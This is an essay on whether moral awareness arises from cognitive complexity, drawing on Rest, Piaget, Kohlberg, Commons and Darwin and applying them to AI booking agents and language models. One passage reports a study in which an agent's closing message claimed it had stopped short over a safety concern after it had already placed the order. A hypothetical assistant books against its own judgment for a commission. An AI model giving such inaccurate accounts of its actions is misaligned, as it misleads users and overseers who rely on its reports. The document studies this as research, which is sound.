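# Whether moral awareness emerges from cognitive complexity, and whether artificial systems could acquire it

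## What moral awareness is and what it would mean for it to emerge

Moral awareness is the capacity to notice that a feature of a situation, such as harm to someone or a broken promise, counts morally for or against an action. Psychologists also call it moral sensitivity. Most adults exercise it so easily that they notice it only when it fails, as when a doctor gives someone bad news in a crowded corridor. Developmental psychologists have long asked whether children's moral thinking grows as they become capable of more complex thought. As artificial systems take on more complex tasks and act more often on people's behalf, a similar question arises about whether they would come to notice what matters morally just by becoming more complex thinkers, or would need something else as well.

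That question is about what a system can recognise. Whether people owe the system itself any moral consideration is a different matter. (People owe an infant a great deal, and the infant recognises very little.)

### Rest's four components

In the 1980s the American psychologist James Rest asked what must happen in a person's mind for moral behaviour to come about. His answer was a set of four processes, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Integrity in Scientific Research* (2002) describes roughly like this:

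- Moral sensitivity is awareness of how one's possible actions would affect other people. It takes imagination, since the cues are often partial, and some knowledge of what causes what.
- Moral judgment is working out which of those actions is most justified.
- Moral motivation is giving moral values priority over the other things a person values, such as a career, pleasure or loyalty to an institution.
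- Moral character is the persistence and practical skill to carry the action through.

Later writers often call the first of these "moral awareness", as *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* does, but they agree less on what it includes. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviewed how psychologists measure it and found three definitions. Rest's own definition combines recognising a moral issue with responding to it emotionally, because he thought no moral cognition was wholly free of feeling. Other researchers include only the recognition. Reynolds, for example, defines moral awareness as "a person's determination that a situation contains moral content" and can legitimately be considered from a moral point of view. A third group also requires the person to treat the issue as important.

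Rest's definition rules out moral awareness in any system without feelings, so no experiment could show that such a system has it. The recognition-only definition is a better starting point for considering machines because it leaves the role of feeling open to argument and perhaps to testing.

Rest put the processes in a logical order but did not think they ran in sequence. Weak motivation can dull sensitivity, for instance. Jordan describes a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s who looked at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died and voted against recalling the car. He later wrote that concern for human life had kept him awake when he started the job, but had faded over his years there. This is one man's recollection, but it fits the model's account of how one process can weaken another.

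### The last accessible room

An assistant, who may be a person or a piece of software, has to book a hotel room for a client. The only room left is an accessible one, with wide doors and a roll-in shower, which the client doesn't need. Halfway through the form, the assistant finds a note from the front desk that another guest, who uses a wheelchair, has asked for this room and will lose it if the booking goes through. A hotel ten minutes away has ordinary rooms free.

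If all four components work, the assistant sees that finishing the task would leave a stranger without a usable room, and that it has other options, such as asking the client or trying the other hotel. It judges that the stranger's need outweighs the client's convenience, and puts that judgment ahead of finishing quickly. Then it books the other hotel, explains why to the client, and tries again when the payment page times out.

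Now let one component fail at a time.

An assistant without moral sensitivity reads the note only as information about availability. One room is left and someone else wants it, so the assistant should hurry. If asked, it would give the right verdict and act on it, but nobody asks. It has noticed the relevant fact but failed to register that the fact matters morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, philosophers who stress moral perception tend to focus on facts of this kind, which ordinary senses and ordinary powers of recognition can pick up.

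An assistant with poor judgment sees the guest's predicament and is ready to act on whatever it decides, but concludes that a client's instruction overrides any need of a third party, however serious. It takes the room in good conscience. (Calling this a failure presupposes a standard of right and wrong on which the conclusion is mistaken. Spotting a failure of sensitivity presupposes less, since people who disagree about the verdict can agree that the guest's need was relevant.)

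When motivation fails, the assistant concludes that it should not book the room but books it anyway, because a finished booking earns a commission or a good rating. In *Assessing Ethical Skills*, Narvaez (2009) frames the test for this component as asking oneself, "Am I willing to forgo the benefits of not taking the best action?"

Finally, an assistant may notice the moral issue, judge it well and intend to do the right thing, but fail to carry it out. For example, it might hold the accessible room while it looks for another, run into an error on the second site, and let the hold become a purchase. Narvaez's checklist for this component includes a question about a backup plan.

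All four assistants produce the same confirmation email, so someone testing the software cannot tell from the outcome alone which component failed. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) gives AI agents booking tools and requests that never mention animal welfare, then scores whether the agent picks an option that exploits animals. This is a sensible measure of conduct, but it does not distinguish an agent that never registered the animals from one that registered them and booked anyway. Good outcomes are also ambiguous, since an assistant might choose the other hotel because it was cheaper.

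Records of what an agent wrote during a task help somewhat. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, includes a task much like the hotel case: booking a hot-tub session for a pregnant woman, with no warning on any page that this is unsafe. In one run, the agent booked a warm pool at 32 °C instead of the hot tub at 40 °C and reported the change. In another, it stopped and asked the user how to proceed. In a third, an agent's closing message cited a serious safety concern and said it had stopped short, though it had already placed the order. This message suggests that the agent had something like recognition of the problem and that the failure occurred at a different step.

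### Do the components come apart in people?

The evidence from humans suggests that they do. Researchers usually measure sensitivity by presenting clues to a problem without saying that there is one. In the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test, which Jordan describes as among the most rigorous, dental students observe an exchange with a patient and then respond as the dentist. Graders score whether they noticed things like the patient's ability to pay or to understand the diagnosis. First-year students' scores correlated moderately with their scores on the Defining Issues Test, Rest's measure of moral judgment (r = 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Among more advanced students the correlation was 0.24, too weak to distinguish from chance. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council concluded that teaching people to reason about ethics will not necessarily teach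 them to notice ethical problems.

Without prompting, people can also overlook many ethical issues. In another study in Jordan's review, researchers interviewed 111 television viewers about a news story on a hit-and-run accident, under the guise of asking for opinions about TV news. On average, the viewers mentioned 3.6 of the 11 ethical issues that the researchers had identified in the coverage.

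The later gap, between moral judgment and behaviour, is more familiar. *Bridging the Divide* observes that many students cheat while believing that cheating is wrong. According to Jordan, moral judgment explains only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in moral behaviour.

### Cognitive complexity

Cognitive complexity is, informally, how many considerations a mind can represent and coordinate, and at how many levels. In the hotel case, a very simple thinker represents only that the client wants the room. A more complex thinker compares the client's wish with the guest's need. An even more complex thinker also asks what accessible rooms are for and whether the client would have given the same instruction knowing the facts, and includes the answers in the comparison. Each step uses the results of earlier steps.

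Cognitive complexity differs from IQ, which ranks a person against others on a set of test problems. Someone may solve such problems quickly and still think about other people in a simplistic, one-sided way. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) report in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* that scores on the Defining Issues Test predict outcomes such as conduct and professional decisions beyond what general intelligence predicts. This finding concerns moral judgment, so it is only indirect evidence about moral awareness, but it is evidence against equating moral development with IQ.

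Complexity is also not the same as knowledge. An assistant could know every accessibility regulation and still fail to connect any of them with the note on the screen. Jordan describes a somewhat similar pattern in a study of medical students in their first three years. The number of technical medical issues they found in a case rose every year, while the number of ethical issues peaked in the second year and was no higher in the third than in the first. The researchers had explicitly asked for ethical issues, so the study provides little evidence about whether students would notice them unprompted.

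In artificial systems, model scale, the count of adjustable numbers inside a model, measures size rather than cognitive complexity. Larger models may well coordinate more considerations, but this has to be checked case by case. A model of fixed size can often coordinate more of them when it works through a problem in writing before answering.

### Three claims in one

"Moral awareness emerges from complexity" means, at a minimum, that the capacity appears as thinking grows more complex, without anyone building it in separately. The phrase can mean any of three claims, which differ in strength.

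The weakest claim is that complexity and moral awareness tend to rise together. A flat or falling trend across many minds of differing complexity would count against it, if the tests did not point out the moral issue. A single brilliant but morally oblivious person would not refute it.

According to the necessity claim, moral awareness cannot occur below some level of complexity. One counterexample would refute this, such as a small child, an animal or a very simple program that reliably picks out what matters morally in unfamiliar situations. But defenders can always reply that the threshold is lower than they had thought, so the claim has content only if they name a level in advance.

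According to the sufficiency claim, enough complexity guarantees moral awareness. This claim would justify the most confidence about future machines, but it is also the most vulnerable to counterexamples. It would be refuted by a mind above the stated level of complexity that had the relevant facts and still consistently failed to recognize that they mattered morally. A mind that recognized this but did not care would refute only the stronger claim that complexity makes a mind good, because what it lacks is motivation.

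None of these follows from the correlation. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies rise together because both depend on age, and neither produces the other. The same could be true of moral awareness, since children whose thinking is becoming more complex are also making friends, going to school and being corrected by adults. Artificial systems have a different mixture of causes, but their training shows that these are hardly easier to separate.

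### Language models, performance and competence

Most of the evidence about machines comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text, broken into short pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers can turn a language model into an agent like the booking assistant by connecting it to tools that let it click buttons or fill in forms.

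Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. They do this by reducing −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. This quantity is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. In post-training, developers turn this predictor into a usable assistant. They train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning from human feedback to make it more likely to give the kind of answer people rate highly. Many developers also reward it for solving tasks whose results a computer can check.

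Both phases make a morally sensible answer harder to interpret. The pre-training text contains a vast amount of human moral talk, very likely including complaints about people who take accessible rooms they do not need. Post-training then rewards considerate replies. A model that objects to the hotel booking might be responding to the guest's need, or it might be reproducing what people usually write in such cases and what raters like to read.

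Some researchers therefore distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, co-author of a 2026 *Nature* paper on testing for the difference, told the UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues instead define moral competence as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which is closer to performance in May's sense. They also object to tests that highlight the moral features of a case in advance. Such tests skip the first of Rest's components.

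One way to look for competence is to vary the case. Moving the hotel booking from Monday to Tuesday should change nothing, but if the other guest doesn't need an accessible room, the objection should weaken or disappear. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) addresses irrelevant changes like the first, on the premise that a morally sensitive model should identify much the same moral features in two prompts with the same moral structure, even if one is full of distracting detail. The model must also respond when something relevant changes, since a model that answered "harm and fairness" to everything would be perfectly stable.

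### The competing views

Lawrence Kohlberg described six ordered stages of moral reasoning. Psychologists in his tradition hold that moral recognition increases with cognitive complexity, because only a mind that can relate several points of view to one another can recognize certain moral considerations. Others think intelligence produces a conscience only in social creatures that have feelings.

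Some philosophers believe that reasoning alone could lead an agent to moral concern, because a thorough enough reasoner would find no good reason to count only its own interests. This view conflicts with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Another view holds that moral awareness requires phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. On this view, a system that has no experiences could apply moral words to situations without being aware of anything moral in them.

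On narrower proposals, moral awareness depends on specific abilities, usually theory of mind (representing what others believe, want and feel), self-reflection (representing and revising one's own reasons), and learning from feedback, as children learn from praise and blame.

People also disagree about how to interpret a system that states that an act is wrong and then performs it. Some take the act as proof that the system never really recognized the wrong. Others see a failure of motivation or follow-through, as one would expect from Rest's model.

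## The view that moral recognition rises with cognitive complexity

Noticing that something matters morally requires having it in mind in some form. An AI assistant booking the last accessible room, for example, will not see another guest's need as a reason to stop unless it represents that guest as someone with needs. Psychologists in the tradition of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg can use this point to argue that moral recognition rises with cognitive complexity. That argument is stronger than one based only on the fact that moral and intellectual growth go together in children.

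Some moral considerations take more thinking to recognize than others. To see that a shove was wrong because it hurt, a child needs to understand little more than that the other child is hurting and that the shove caused it. To see that someone has jumped a queue, the child needs to understand a shared rule that relates several people's wishes, since everyone would like to go first but puts up with waiting. A guest who complains that a hotel's booking rules, taken together, leave disabled travellers without rooms is thinking about how a whole system of rules affects people. Someone who adds that no booking system is fair if it works only by ignoring one group's claims is using a principle for judging such systems.

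Each of these contains the simpler ones. A mind must be able to represent other people as wanting things before it can understand a rule about taking turns, and it must grasp rules before it can use a principle for judging systems of them. No mind can form a representation until it has the parts and some way of combining them. Recognising any moral consideration therefore requires some minimum level of thinking.

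This view applies the necessity claim to each moral consideration separately, so it allows that a toddler can be aware of harm but unaware of unfair procedure.

It doesn't follow that cognitive complexity is enough for moral recognition. It is enough only if a mind that can represent a consideration will also take it as counting for or against what it does. A good con artist represents the victim's hopes, fears and savings in fine detail, and treats them all as leverage. Kohlberg offered a reason to accept this further premise, at least for people. A course page, *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning*, quotes him describing morality as the product of a universal human tendency toward empathy or role-taking and a universal human concern for justice. If he was right, children already have some concern for others and for justice, and growing complexity lets them apply it to more considerations.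 That doesn't explain where the concern comes from, and a machine might not start with any.

### Broken cups and a stolen drug

Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, told children about two boys. One had broken fifteen cups while trying to help his mother, and the other had broken one while trying to steal cookies. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, reports that younger children thought the helpful boy had done worse because he broke more. From about ten or eleven, children were more likely to judge each boy by his intention. Their view of rules changed at around the same age. Younger children thought adults or God had set the rules permanently, while older ones thought players could change them if everyone agreed.

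Piaget attributed these changes to a reorganisation of the child's thinking. Simply Psychology's *Piaget's Theory of Moral Development* calls this decentring, in which the child moves beyond its own viewpoint and begins to weigh other people's intentions and circumstances. It describes decentring as necessary but not sufficient for moral development.

The cups are a hard test, though, because the damage differs by a factor of fifteen. A child who knows that stealing cookies is naughty may still be distracted by the number of broken cups. Later researchers, using simpler stories, found children taking account of intentions at younger ages. The result is therefore better evidence about how children combine intention and damage than about whether they notice either one.

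Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended the interviews into adolescence. His core sample was 72 boys in Chicago aged 10, 13 and 16. In the best known of the stories he gave them, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her, and charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only about $1,000. The druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

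For scoring purposes the verdict did not matter. Kohlberg wanted the reasons, and he sorted them into six stages on three levels:

- Preconventional. At Stage 1, right means whatever the people in charge permit and don't punish. At Stage 2, it means what serves one's own needs, including by fair trades with others.
- Conventional. At Stage 3, it means being a good person, with kind motives, in the eyes of family and friends. At Stage 4, it means obeying the law and doing one's duty so that society holds together.
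- Postconventional. At Stage 5, laws are agreements that people may criticise and change, and that have to protect certain basic rights. At Stage 6, universal principles of justice come first, with equal respect for every person.

Crain quotes answers from all three levels. A boy at Stage 2 said Heinz might steal the drug if he wanted his wife to live, but didn't have to if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking. A respondent at Stage 4 said that if everybody set up his own beliefs about right and wrong, "you would have chaos". A young man at Stage 5 said that life is more important than property, that Heinz should steal the drug even for a stranger, and that the judge should uphold the law by giving him a light punishment.

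The boy treats the wife as something Heinz may or may not want. The man worried about chaos has to consider more, because he must imagine everyone acting as Heinz did and ask what would happen to the law. The young man judges the law itself. He also separates what Heinz should do from what the court should do about it, a distinction the boy does not make.

Kohlberg (1971), in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, argues that each moral stage draws distinctions missing from the one before and fits them into a larger structure. His clearest example is a boy called Tommy. Asked at ten whether it is better to save one important person or many unimportant ones, Tommy chose the many because together they would own more furniture. His answer was defensible, but he had not separated the worth of people from the worth of their belongings. At thirteen, he valued a dying woman's life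 for her usefulness to her husband, who could get a new wife, though "it's not really the same". At sixteen, he valued it for the husband's attachment to her. Although Tommy had an IQ of 120, Kohlberg considered him slow to develop in moral judgment.

Kohlberg also thought the sequence was the same across cultures and only the details varied with local circumstances. When he asked boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife, many said yes, because otherwise he would have to pay for her funeral. In an Atayal village, where funerals cost less, boys at the same stage said the man needed his wife to cook for him. Sonnert and Commons (1994), in *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, cite data from more than thirty societies in which people moved through the stages in the same order but stopped at different points.

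Besides a fixed order, the argument from parts and wholes needs some evidence that the earlier stage is a component of the later one. Children reliably learn nursery rhymes before they learn to drive, but knowing the rhymes is not part of driving. Kohlberg's comprehension studies come closer to providing this evidence. Children could follow arguments from every stage up to their own and often from the next one up. They mostly could not follow arguments from higher stages, although Kohlberg mentions that some managed two stages up.

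### Does logic set a ceiling?

In a 1971 article, *The Adolescent as a Philosopher*, Kohlberg and Carol Gilligan explicitly linked the moral stages to Piaget's stages of logical thought. In concrete operations, a child reasons systematically about actual things and knows, for instance, that pouring juice into a taller glass doesn't make more of it. In formal operations, an adolescent reasons about possibilities and tests hypotheses. Kohlberg and Gilligan held that each logical stage was necessary but not sufficient for the matching moral stage. Broadly, concrete operations allow Stages 1 and 2, the beginnings of formal thought allow the conventional stages, and fully formal thought allows the postconventional ones. Kohlberg later described the level of someone's logic as "a certain ceiling" on how far their moral reasoning can develop, in a passage quoted in *Kohlberg's Theory of Moral Reasoning*.

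If the claim is right, researchers who sort people by logical stage and moral stage should find many whose logic is ahead of their moral reasoning and none whose moral reasoning is ahead of their logic. Kohlberg reported this pattern in 1975. More than half of late adolescents and adults were capable of full formal reasoning, but only about one adult in ten reasoned at Stage 5 or 6, and all of those were formal reasoners.

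Smith (1978), in *Moral Reasoning: its Relation to Logical Thinking and Role-Taking*, tested 100 children aged 8 to 14. Logical thinking, role-taking (seeing a situation from someone else's position) and moral reasoning were all positively correlated. Children at Stage 2 of moral reasoning tended to have consolidated concrete operations, and there was some evidence that children reach corresponding levels in logic first, then role-taking, then moral reasoning. Many of the children scored high on logic, and some had reached formal operations, but only five had reached Stage 3 of moral reasoning.

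Those five cases are strong evidence that complexity is not sufficient, at least if complexity means the kind of logic Piaget tested. They are much weaker evidence that it is necessary. So few children were at the conventional level that the sample was unlikely to include one who got there without the logic, even if such children exist.

An experiment is more informative here than a survey because it can show which children advance to a higher stage. In 1980, Lawrence Walker exposed schoolchildren who reasoned at Stage 2 to Stage 3 arguments. The children who advanced were those who already had both the beginnings of formal thought and the matching level of perspective-taking. This is the best support for the claim that cognitive development limits moral development, although it covers only the move from Stage 2 to Stage 3.

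Perspective-taking may also limit moral reasoning less as children get older. *Moral Development and its Relation to Perspective Taking Ability* compared children aged 5–6, 8–9 and 11–12. Both abilities improved with age, but perspective-taking had a significant effect on moral reasoning only in the youngest group. This is roughly what one would expect if perspective-taking were a necessary condition, because once nearly everyone has it, it no longer explains why some reason better than others.

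All of these comparisons depend on the researcher's judgment of how good an answer must be to count as formal logic or as Stage 3. If the moral interview is harder to pass, perhaps because children must explain their reasons at length, logic will seem to come first regardless of how the two are actually related. The field lacked a way to measure the complexity of moral and logical tasks on the same scale.

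### Orders of hierarchical complexity

The model of hierarchical complexity, developed by Michael Commons, a psychologist at Harvard Medical School, treats complexity as primarily a property of tasks. A person's stage in the model depends on which tasks the person gets right.

Commons, in *Introduction to the Model of Hierarchical Complexity*, distinguishes two ways a task can be complex. Horizontal complexity is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to settle the matter, so one flipped penny takes one question and two pennies take two. Hierarchical complexity concerns how many layers of organising the task requires. A phone book, for example, contains an enormous number of facts but almost no layers.

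The order of a task counts those layers. A task A has order n, written h(A) = n, when it meets three conditions:

1. It takes at least two actions of order n − 1 as its parts.
2. It organises and transforms those actions.
3. The organisation is not arbitrary, and those actions could not achieve it by themselves.

A person S facing a set of tasks T then has the stage

stage(S, T) = max{h(A) : A is in T and S completed A successfully}.

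In words, it is the highest order at which the person got at least one task right. There are no half-successes, so stages on this model come in whole steps. (Piaget was warier. He wrote that his facts formed "a continuum that cannot be cut up into sections", and that he used stages for convenience.)

Commons's example is 3 × (4 + 1). Adding and multiplying are both tasks of the "primary" order, number 7 on his scale. To evaluate the expression, a child must coordinate them, either by adding inside the brackets first or by distributing the multiplication (3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15), so the task belongs to order 8, "concrete". The condition that the coordination not be arbitrary matters because the same two operations in the wrong arrangement, 3 × 4 + 1, give 13.

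Sonnert and Commons build the moral orders the same way. At the concrete order, a child deals with particular rights and obligations. The abstract order groups these into general categories, "rights" and "duties". The formal order relates the categories to each other, the systematic order combines such relations into a system, and the metasystematic order coordinates whole systems through a principle. The table applies this to the hotel, using the ages and moral stages that Sonnert and Commons give.

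| Order | Moral stage | Approximate age | A thought about the hotel room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (8) | 2/3 | 8–10 | "She asked for that room and he paid for this one." |
| Abstract (9) | 3 | 10–12 | "Guests have rights. Hotels have duties." |
| Formal (10) | 3/4 | 12–17 and over | "If a guest has a right to a usable room, the hotel has a duty to keep one free." |
| Systematic (11) | 4 | 18 and over | "First come, first served only works alongside a rule that sets accessible rooms aside." |
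| Metasystematic (12) | 5 | 20 and over | "Between two booking systems, reject the one that leaves the worst-off guests worse off still." |

Formal thought lets a person connect rights with duties rather than just list them, so someone who learns of a right can infer a duty that nobody has mentioned.

It follows from these definitions that nobody can complete a task of order 10 without the actions of order 9 that compose it. Experiments can still settle whether recognising a given wrong is a task of the order that Sonnert and Commons assign to it. In the arithmetic example, Commons notes that a child can reach the right answer by simply adding, as in 5 + 5 + 5, without doing the harder task. Someone may likewise arrive at "that isn't fair to her" by a simpler route than the one in the table, perhaps from having heard people say it about similar cases.

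Researchers have tested the orders with Rasch analysis, a statistical method that puts people and tasks on one scale. If a person's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is b, the model gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). The chance is 50 percent when ability equals difficulty and about 88 percent when ability is two units higher. The analyst estimates the difficulties from people's answers and can then check whether higher-order tasks were harder.

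Theo Dawson applied the method to moral reasoning, the subject Kohlberg had studied. She pooled four sets of moral interviews that separate teams had collected over some thirty years, and the stages came out in the order Kohlberg had given them. Commons reports a 1997 study with Goodheart and Dawson in which a task's order of complexity correlated 0.92 with the stage of people's performance. On written tests of moral reasoning, the correlation between an item's complexity and its difficulty varies from 0.29 to 0.77. Complexity is therefore part of what makes moral questions hard, accounting for about 8 percent of the differences in difficulty at the low end and about 59 percent at the high end.

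Nearly all this evidence concerns moral judgment rather than recognition, because the interviewer has already pointed out the problem. A child who is asked "Should the husband have done that?" can infer that there is something to disapprove of. This weakens the claim that cognitive complexity is sufficient for moral recognition more than the claim that it is necessary. Although people who cannot use a consideration when asked about it are unlikely to notice it unasked, those who can use it may still fail to notice it.

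### What young children already know

Elliot Turiel, who had worked with Kohlberg, came to think that Kohlberg's stages underestimated young children. According to Kohlberg, a child at Stage 1 judges by punishment and power. Turiel and his colleagues tested this by asking children whether hitting would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Many children of three or four say that it would still be wrong, because it hurts. The same children accept that the teacher can change the rules about clothes or snacks. They already separate moral rules from conventional ones, and Lumen Learning's *Moral Development* reports that some forty years of research has supported the distinction in children, adolescents and adults.

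Kohlberg had a similar case at home. He describes how his son, at four, gave up meat for six months because it is bad to kill animals, and held out against his parents' arguments. Nobody had threatened to punish the boy for eating meat. Kohlberg explained it as a natural empathic response to death and pain. (On hearing about a seal hunt, the boy announced that he would be willing to eat the hunters, so the principle was not yet fully general.)

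A defender of the complexity view can answer that harm is a simple consideration. The inference "there's no rule, but it still hurts, so it's still wrong" looks like the kind of simple deduction that Commons places at the preoperational order, which Sonnert and Commons date to ages four to six. Some of the children Turiel studied were a little younger, but not by enough to refute the view. This reply preserves the general argument but gives up Kohlberg's description of early childhood. It also lowers the threshold after the fact, so the claim that complexity is necessary has little content for harm and applies mainly to more complex considerations, such as fair procedure or unjust law.

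Carol Gilligan, Kohlberg's co-author in 1971, later criticized his stages, which he had developed from interviews with boys. Her book *In a Different Voice* (1982) argues that they ranked a concern with rights and justice above a concern with care and relationships, which she heard more often from women. In her best-known example, two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, respond to the Heinz dilemma, and Jake scores higher on Kohlberg's scale. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy looks for another way, such as a loan or a longer talk with the druggist, because she worries that if Heinz goes to prison, his wife may fall ill again with nobody to help her.

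The claim about women has not held up well. Walker's 1984 review of the studies found few differences between the sexes, especially where men and women had similar education and jobs. But Amy's answer is a problem for the scale whether a girl or a boy gives it. She has noticed how the theft would later affect the wife, and that the druggist is a person who might change his mind. These facts are morally relevant, and some take a fair amount of thought to see. A scale that gives her little credit for them is a poor measure of moral awareness in general, because it covers only one family of considerations. The model of hierarchical complexity doesn't require this limit, since thoughts about care can be ranked by order just as well as thoughts about rights.

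### Reasons that come afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that people recognise right and wrong by reasoning. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), he argued that moral judgments usually begin as quick intuitions and that people then look for reasons to support them. He and his colleagues had told people about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people said at once that it was wrong. When the interviewer refuted their reasons, many kept their judgment and admitted they couldn't explain it. If this is how moral judgment generally works, Kohlberg's interviews measure how well people argue for conclusions they have already reached by intuition.

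Part of the complexity view still holds. An intuition is about something, so nobody can feel that flash of disapproval without grasping that the two people are siblings. Someone with no idea of a conflict of interest won't have intuitions about one. The argument from parts and wholes applies to whatever a mind must represent, whether it reasons slowly or reacts in half a second.

Kohlberg could also point to evidence that the stages are related to behaviour, which they should not be if they measured only skill at making excuses. He reports a study in which researchers gave a hundred sixth-graders a chance to cheat. Of those below Stage 5, 75 percent cheated, compared with 20 percent of those at Stage 5 or 6. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter ordered people to give what they believed were severe electric shocks, 75 percent of those at Stage 6 refused or quit, compared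 with 13 percent of the rest.

Later changes to the theory cast doubt on these figures. In the later version that Sonnert and Commons describe, fully postconventional thinking appears only after early adulthood, so there should have been almost no sixth-graders at Stage 5. Kohlberg also stopped scoring people at Stage 6 because, Crain explains, he and other researchers were not finding anyone who reasoned that way consistently, and he had come to think his dilemmas could not distinguish Stage 6 from Stage 5. Something other than the stages as psychologists now define them probably set those children and Milgram subjects apart.

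A more practical worry is that the interview rewards people for talking well, since a scorer has only their words to go on. Kohlberg was aware of this. Crain notes that people at Stage 1 and Stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law, and that the difference shows only when the interviewer asks why. People at Stage 4 also speak of a "right to life", but base it on the authority of their religion or society. So vocabulary alone will not earn a high score, but respondents still have to put the underlying idea into words, and some people are better at that than others. Kohlberg found that children understand arguments they cannot produce. The Defining Issues Test reduces the problem for people who can read the items, because it gives them ready-made considerations to rate.

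People who struggle to express their moral reasoning probably recognise more than their scores suggest. Language models' scores may instead overstate what they recognise, because the models produce fluent moral argument whether or not they have anything like the cognitive structure it would reflect in a person.

### Stages for machines

Before language models made that worry pressing, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleague Stephan Bugaj had adapted the stages for artificial minds. They set out their scheme in 2008, and Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates it. It has four stages:

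- A pre-ethical mind has basic empathy, but erratically, and shows no consistent regard for other people's rights, intentions or feelings.
- A mind with conventional ethics appreciates the golden rule, has a working though limited theory of mind, and understands the idea of law and order.
- A mind with mature ethics tries to make its principles into a coherent system. It uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people and situations, and to decide when to go along with empathy and when not to.
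- A mind with reflective ethics examines its deepest beliefs and is open to changing them. It also watches itself for lapses into earlier stages.

Goertzel thinks few humans come close to the reflective stage and that artificial systems could eventually go well beyond us.

The stages in Goertzel's list seem to increase in complexity, but they also include empathy from the start, and he does not explain how a machine would acquire it. He says advanced systems should reach the higher stages "if appropriately designed and educated", but he doubts they will if the first such systems develop from software that unquestioningly pursues the goals of a company or an army. His position is a form of the necessity claim with several other conditions attached. He offers it as a theory and reports no experiment in which a system moves from one stage to the next.

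Machines also may not move through the stages in order. A child takes many years to progress from the lower stages to the higher ones. A language model's training text includes both playground threats and the speeches of Martin Luther King, so there is no obvious reason for the model to produce Stage 2 arguments before Stage 5 ones. Researchers have since scored language models on Kohlberg's scale, but a high score doesn't show whether the model did the harder task or found an easier way to the same answer.

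Commons's table puts computer programs at order 0, below an infant who reaches for a rattle. This fits badly with his definition of stage, by which a program that correctly solves an algebra problem has performed at order 10 on that task. One could reply that the programmer organised the steps and the machine only carried them out. That reply is reasonable for a calculator but much less convincing for a language model, because its developers never wrote the steps down.

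Zgliczyński-Cuber (2025) proposes in *The AI Ethical Resonance Hypothesis* that advanced AI systems, if designed for the purpose, may come to detect moral patterns that humans miss because of their biology, culture and limited cognition. He calls such systems "ethical resonators" and describes three levels. A system first picks out regularities in ethical material, then abstracts rules from them, and finally finds "meta-patterns" that hold across different systems of rules. He compares rule abstraction to Kohlberg's conventional level and the search for meta-patterns to the postconventional one. He says the likeness is functional rather than experiential, because the system would lack a human's social motives and personal commitment.

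Zgliczyński-Cuber predicts that sufficiently complex AI systems will show emergent abilities to recognise ethical patterns, that these patterns will carry over between cultures, and that they will be more coherent than existing ethical systems. The first prediction treats complexity as sufficient but does not specify how much is needed, so no system's failure could refute it. His hypothesis also calls for "purposefully designed cognitive structures", which suggests that complexity alone would not be enough. He accepts that the highest level remains hypothetical for ethics, and that the closest results so far come from fields with well-defined structures, such as mathematics.

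His tests for a genuine meta-pattern raise a larger difficulty. The pattern should appear in many cultures, be internally consistent, stay stable over time and yield judgments about new cases. The rule that outsiders matter less than one's own people would do fairly well on all four. A system that found this rule would have learned something true about human moralities, but it would still have to recognize that outsiders' suffering counts.

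## The view that intelligence yields a conscience only in social, feeling creatures

A theory that moral recognition grows out of complex thought still has to explain where concern for others comes from. Charles Darwin started from that concern in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874), proposing that any animal with well-marked social instincts "would inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. By social instincts he meant inherited tendencies to enjoy others' company, sympathise with them and help them, including the affection between parents and young.

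In this argument, intellect acts on instincts that are already there. Darwin thought natural selection had produced these instincts, since communities with many sympathetic members would flourish and rear the most offspring. In a letter to the politician John Morley, which the Darwin Correspondence Project quotes, he explained that he called intellectual activity "the secondary basis of conscience" because it developed later.

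Darwin's proposition is that social instincts and intellect are together sufficient for a conscience. It leaves open whether a mind could acquire one some other way. Darwin went further when writing about people, calling a man with no trace of social instincts "an unnatural monster". He thought that someone without sympathy, whose selfish desires always won, had nothing to restrain him except fear of punishment and the thought that regard for others might serve his own interests in the long run.

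### From sympathy to conscience

The first of the four steps in Darwin's argument is that animals living in groups feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. Darwin repeats a naturalist's account of dogs attacking a troop of baboons as it crossed a valley in Abyssinia. The troop escaped up the hillside, except for a youngster about six months old, and a large male came back down past the dogs to fetch it. This sympathy extends only to the animal's own group, not to the whole species.

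Hunger and anger are strong for a while, then fade and are hard to recall vividly, but the social instincts are always present. An animal with a good memory that had satisfied its hunger at a companion's expense would later feel painful regret, because it would compare a faint memory of hunger with a concern for its companion that it still felt.

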